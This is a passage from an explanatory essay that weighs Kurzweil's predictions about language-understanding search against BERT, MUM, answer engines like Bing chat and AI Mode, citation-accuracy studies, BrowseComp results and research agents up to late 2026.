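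BERT may rarely need word order to rank search results well. Rau and Kamps (2022), in *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?*, shuffled the words of every query and passage in MS MARCO, then trained and tested a BERT ranker on the shuffled text. It scored 66.7 on a 100-point measure of the top ten results, compared with 69.0 for an ordinary BERT ranker and 48.0 for BM25, so BERT kept about nine-tenths of its advantage over BM25 without word order. The ordinary ranker did rely on order to some extent, since its score dropped to 51.8 when Rau and Kamps shuffled only the test text.

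Rau and Kamps credit most of the gain to a better grasp of what individual words mean and to the direct comparison of query and passage. That is still an advance in natural language understanding. Talk to Books no longer returned Judas when "betrayed" was changed to "sold out", and a model that relates the two has gone beyond matching words. But this is not enough for the visa query, because once the words are shuffled, a Brazilian's trip to America and an American's trip to Brazil are the same query. Queries that depend on word order are probably a small share of searches, so an average over all searches is weak evidence of how well BERT handled the ones Google advertised.

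### MUM

In May 2021 Google announced the Multitask Unified Model (MUM), a successor to BERT for questions that BERT could not handle. Google's *MUM* gives the example of a hiker who has climbed Mt. Adams, wants to climb Mt. Fuji next fall and asks what to do differently to prepare. Google conceded that search engines at the time could not answer this as an expert would. A good answer has to compare the mountains using facts that may well be on different pages. The two are about the same height, but fall is the rainy season on Mt. Fuji, so the hiker may need a waterproof jacket.

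MUM could write text as well as interpret it, whereas Google had used BERT to rank pages and choose snippets. Google trained MUM in 75 languages, so that a page in Japanese might help answer a question asked in English. It also designed MUM to work with pictures as well as text, so that a user might eventually photograph a pair of boots and ask whether they were suitable for hiking Mt. Fuji. Google called MUM 1,000 times more powerful than BERT but didn't explain what it had measured.

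Google mostly described what MUM could do later. Search Engine Land noted that the Mt. Fuji search shown at Google's developer conference was a simulation. In August 2021, ETCentric's *Google AI-Enabled MUM Aims to Reinvent, Empower Search* reported that the model was not yet open to the public, though Google had used it to improve searches about COVID-19 vaccines. Google's later post *How AI powers great search results* confirmed that use and promised searches combining a picture with text, but added that MUM did not help rank ordinary results. MUM is therefore good evidence of what Google's researchers were working on during the forecast period, but not of what people could do with a search engine.

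### Which parts of the forecast had arrived

The part of Kurzweil's forecast about reading for meaning has the strongest case. In February 2014 he predicted a noticeable advance, and BERT's change to one in ten searches is a reasonable candidate. In March he predicted that reading would be part of the basis of search. BERT's use in almost every English query from 2020 fits that well, even though Google still used PageRank and word matching. However, Google's announcements were about web pages, while Kurzweil had included books. BERT's reading was also shallow by the standard of his red Volvo example, which it met inconsistently.

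Featured snippets made the shallowness of Google's language understanding matter less. Engadget's *Google now understands more conversational search queries* (2019) describes a search for how old Taylor Swift was "when Kanye went on stage". Google had previously returned a video of the incident, but with BERT it showed an extract from a BBC article with Swift's age highlighted. The BBC's journalist had already connected her age to the event. Similarly, if an engine found and copied the sentence "John sold his red Volvo to Mary", the user could see who owns the car even if the engine hadn't worked it out. Snippets only help when one passage contains everything the user needs, which is why the Mt. Fuji question was hard.

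Google Search could not yet answer paragraph-long questions. The visa query is eight words long. The Mt. Fuji question, as Google worded it at its conference, has 20, and Google presented it as too difficult for the search engines of 2021. A paragraph with several conditions would have been even harder.

In the forms Google released, BERT and MUM ran only when someone searched. They did not carry out standing research tasks or deliver new findings that people hadn't asked for.

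Google Search also lacked the dialogue Kurzweil had described. If the links and the snippet did not help, the user had to think of a better query. Google said in 2021 that people made an average of eight queries for a complex task like the hiker's.

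## Search services that write answers, from 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and Google began testing a rival that May. Both were answer engines, search services in which a large language model reads retrieved pages and writes an answer, usually with citations. A large language model is a neural network that is trained on very large amounts of text and can write in ordinary language. Answer engines could take long questions and hold a conversation, which Google Search could not do in 2022.

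### How an answer engine works

The engine first turns the question into several searches, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". In Google's example, a user wants a table comparing the taste, ease of use and equipment of different ways to brew coffee. A keyword engine would have to find a page that already had such a table, but an answer engine can search for each method separately and build the table itself. Google does this in AI Mode, its conversational form of search. According to Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode*, some AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary results, also use the technique, and the searches can include Google's shopping and finance data.

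The engine then retrieves results for each search. Search Engine Journal reports that Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, says the searches run in parallel and the system combines their results into one answer. This retrieval builds on Google's traditional ranking, so the older methods still help decide which pages the language model receives.

The service gives the model the question and passages from those pages, and the model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, given the question, the passages and the answer so far. If a passage gives someone's birth year as 1906, "1906" becomes much more likely to follow "was born in". But the probabilities also depend on what the model learned in training, so it can write a sentence that doesn't come from the passages and cite a page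 that doesn't support it.

### The oldest justice in 1980

Marcus and Davis asked Talk to Books, Kurzweil's book-search experiment, "Who was the oldest Supreme Court justice in 1980?" In *Rebooting AI* they explain that the tool failed to give the answer, William Brennan, because no sentence in its books stated it. A person could work it out from an online list of justices in a couple of minutes.

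An answer engine could run one search for the court's members in 1980 and another for the justices' birth dates. The first should produce nine names, and the second should show that Brennan was born in April 1906 and that the next oldest, Warren Burger and Lewis Powell, were both born in September 1907. The model then has to find which of the nine was born first. It needs the list of members to rule out former justices such as William O. Douglas, who was born in 1898 but retired in 1975. It also can't rely on a page that matches the words "oldest Supreme Court justice", because that page may well be about Oliver Wendell Holmes, who served until he was 90. It has to cite pages for both the membership and the dates, since neither alone supports the answer.

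The question is no longer a reliable test of this procedure, because Marcus and Davis printed the missing sentence in their own book. A model trained since 2019 may have learned the answer directly, and even a tool like Talk to Books could find it if its collection included that book. A tester would do better to pick a different year.

### Two kinds of reading

During training, the language model in an answer engine processes an enormous amount of text once or a few times, and each passage slightly adjusts the numbers in the network. When someone asks a question, the model processes a few retrieved passages in full.

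SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Supreme Court, tested how well a chatbot could answer from its training alone. It asked an early version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had limited knowledge of events after 2021, 50 questions about the court. The chatbot got 21 right and 26 wrong, and gave three answers that were literally true but incomplete or misleading. For example, it correctly named Belva Ann Lockwood as the first woman to argue before the court, but gave the wrong year. Chatbots often retain the gist of a subject from training better than its dates. A later version corrected several of the errors when SCOTUSblog retested it, so better training helps, but it can't supply facts from after the training ended.

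Retrieved passages can supply recent facts, and the user can check them, but their coverage is limited. Kurzweil imagined a computer that read every page on the web for its meaning. Google's index is the part of Google that comes closest to covering every page, and Google adds billions of new pages to it a day, according to AI Search Decoded's *Google I/O 2026 Debrief* (2026). But indexing a page involves much less analysis than a large language model gives to a passage. The model receives only the passages that weaker methods select, so if they miss the one page with the answer, the model can't use it.

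This is still closer to Kurzweil's idea than it may appear, because training resembles the way Watson read encyclopedias in advance. Unlike Watson, however, a language model usually can't identify the page a fact came from, so answer engines need the second kind of reading.

### Release dates

Kurzweil's February 2014 forecast had until February 2022 to come true, and his TED forecast had until March 2024. The table shows when the main products became available to the public.

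| Product | First release | Wider release |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's chat search | 7 February 2023, limited preview with a waitlist | 4 May 2023, no waitlist |
| Google's Search Generative Experience | 25 May 2023, US volunteers from a waitlist | 8 November 2023, volunteers in more than 120 countries |
| AI Overviews | 14 May 2024, the general public in the US | 28 October 2024, more than 100 countries |
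| AI Mode | 5 March 2025, paying US subscribers who opted in | 20 May 2025, all US users; worldwide by October 2025 |

When Microsoft (2023) launched Bing's chat search, anyone could try sample queries, but people had to join a waitlist for the full version. Microsoft promised to extend the preview to millions within weeks. Three months after the launch, the service was using GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, according to Mehdi's *Announcing the next wave of AI innovation with Microsoft Bing and Edge*.

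All these products came too late for the February forecast. Bing's chat search met the TED forecast's deadline by more than a year, and had been open without a waitlist for ten months when that deadline passed. Google's case is less clear, because its experimental version met the deadline but was open only to volunteers, and AI Overviews reached the American public about two months late. Search Engine Journal reported that AI Overviews were reaching more than 1 billion people a month by the time of Google's results for the third quarter of 2024. A year later, AI Mode had over 75 million daily users and was available in 40 languages, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025).

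### Search in late 2026

In May 2026 Google connected AI Overviews to AI Mode, so users can read a summary above the results and continue into a conversation about it. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) also announced a new search box that accepts pictures, files, videos and open browser tabs. By November, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) was describing AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search as becoming one product.

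AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). AI Mode, Google's conversational search product, had more than 1 billion, according to chief executive Sundar Pichai in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Monthly figures include people who used a feature once, so AI Mode's share of searches is a better measure of how much people rely on it. That share was 6.8 percent in October, according to data from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, cited in Goodwin's *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (2026). Most searches in that sample therefore still took place outside AI Mode, although an AI Overview may have appeared above the links.

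Google reserves its strongest models for people who pay. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* that in November 2026 Google extended Gemini 4 Carbon in AI Mode from its most expensive subscription to the cheaper Pro plan. Test results for the best available model therefore may not apply to the answers most people get.

The main rival is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which gained web search for paying users in October 2024. Google's chatbot app, Gemini, has been catching up. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) cites estimates from Comscore, a measurement company, for prompts to seven assistants in the United States. ChatGPT's share fell from 70 percent in January 2026 to 50 percent in June, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent. Comscore did not disclose its sample sizes or margins of error. The shares also include prompts that are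 not searches, such as requests to write emails or computer code.

### Whether the citations hold up

Citations let a user check an answer, but in the first answer engines they were often wrong. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to queries drawn from a pool of 1,450. On average, the cited pages fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. YouChat's 11.1 percent greatly lowered the first average, which was 65 percent for the other three. Answers that people rated more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations.

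These figures describe products from early 2023 and measure how well answers were sourced. A sentence without a supporting citation may still be true, and the model may have understood the question. A supported answer can also reflect a misunderstanding. In May 2024, an AI Overview advised putting glue in pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, an idea that came from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. The answer would have passed a citation check because the page did recommend glue, but the system had mistaken a joke for cooking advice.

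Few users are likely to catch either kind of error by following the links. The Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary on only 1 percent of visits and an ordinary result on 8 percent. Without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15 percent of visits. As EconoTimes points out, the study did not establish that the summaries caused the difference. People may get summaries mostly for questions that need less reading. But the 1 percent figure suggests that users mostly accept the written answer without checking its sources.

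The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested accuracy as well as sourcing in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 percent, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20 percent. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

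The 20 percent figure is the most relevant to whether the assistants understood language, but it only partly measures that. One error was naming Francis as the current pope after his death. A model could make that mistake by misunderstanding a news report, but it could also make it by relying on its training instead of looking for a report, which would be a failure to search. News is especially hard for a system whose training ended months earlier, so the error rate across all questions may be lower. The broadcasters had an interest in the result because the assistants compete with them for readers, but they had the expertise to spot errors in answers about their own stories.

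### Questions that need many pages

The strongest evidence of understanding comes from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025. The question writers started with an obscure fact and wrote a question whose clues fit only that fact. To answer one question, a searcher must find a paper knowing only the conference, a range of several years, and where the first and fourth authors went to university. Checking a proposed answer takes minutes, but a direct search could mean looking up authors for thousands of papers. People who tried the questions for up to two hours solved about 29 percent.

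GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, scored 1.9 percent on BrowseComp with web access. OpenAI's Deep Research, which keeps searching until it can write a report, reached 51.5 percent in early 2025. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* lists ChatGPT's agent, released that summer, at 68.9 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol leads the leaderboard kept by Steel.dev (2026) with 92.2 percent. In separate tests in August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) got its best score, 89.0 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search service and up to 25 rounds of searching.

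To reach such scores, a system has to work out what each clue implies, judge whether a page satisfies it and combine the results, as in the Supreme Court question but usually with more steps, rather than match the words of a question to one page. The scores are much better evidence of understanding than a citation check, but persistence also contributes to them, because a program can rule out candidates that a person would not have time to examine.

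BrowseComp scores are a poor measure of sourcing, because a correct short answer earns full credit whatever page the system cites. They also don't show how often a free summary produced in seconds is right. A system that is good at finding facts may still do poorly at other work on the web. Hale (2026), in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, reported in September that agents still had trouble browsing on their own.

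### Dialogue

Users have moved some way towards the paragraph-long questions that Kurzweil expected. Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional ones. If a traditional query has four words, an AI Mode query has about twelve, which is one sentence at most. This average reflects what people choose to type, and answer engines accept far longer requests.

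Conversational search has also become common. Pichai said in *Q4 earnings call* that many AI Mode queries led to a follow-up question, and Goodwin reports data showing that the average number of prompts per session more than doubled from January to October 2026. In these exchanges, it is mostly the user who questions the engine. Kurzweil also wanted the engine to question the user, as OpenAI's Deep Research does when it asks for clarification before starting work. Deep Research appeared in February 2025, nearly a year after the later forecast window closed. Chatbots could already ask such questions in 2023, but the usage figures don't show how often they did so in search.

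### Standing research

A deep research agent does the sort of project Kurzweil wanted to assign to a search engine. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues describe how the agent searches, uses the results to choose its next query and repeats this until it has an answer. One training attempt often takes hundreds of searches. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks its answers and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good ones. Chen and colleagues built local collections of web pages for the agent to practise on, which cut the time it spent waiting for searches by a factor of 233. Agents trained on these collections did as well on the live web as agents trained on the live web itself.

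But the agent stops once it has delivered its report, whereas Kurzweil wanted the engine to keep scanning for new information. ChatGPT came closer in January 2025, when OpenAI let paying users schedule a request to run repeatedly. In May 2026 Google announced "information agents", which match his description almost exactly. The user states a question, and the agent monitors news sites, blogs, social posts and live data around the clock and sends a written update when something relevant changes. PPC Land called the agents the most structurally novel part of Google's announcement, because they work without further queries from the user. Google planned to offer them that summer, first to Pro and Ultra subscribers, more than four years after the February forecast ran out. Google has published no usage figures for the agents, and the billion users of AI Mode can't be used to estimate how many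 people have set one up.

### Information nobody asked for

OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse to its highest-paying subscribers in September 2025. Each night it researches subjects from the user's past conversations and presents the results in the morning. Google's equivalent, Daily Brief, began in May 2026 for adult subscribers in the United States who had connected their Google apps. Google says it goes through a person's inbox, calendar and tasks overnight, picks out what matters most and suggests what to do next.

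Pulse is closer than Daily Brief to Kurzweil's example of Mary and her supplement, because it can take up a concern from an earlier conversation and look for news on the web. Daily Brief mostly organises information the user has already received. Both are morning digests, so their news can be most of a day old, whereas Kurzweil imagined it arriving within seconds.

Pichai said in July that users "love" Daily Brief but gave no number for it. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, but only subscribers could use Daily Brief. Rijo notes that Google did not disclose how many people pay for its AI plans in its results for that quarter.
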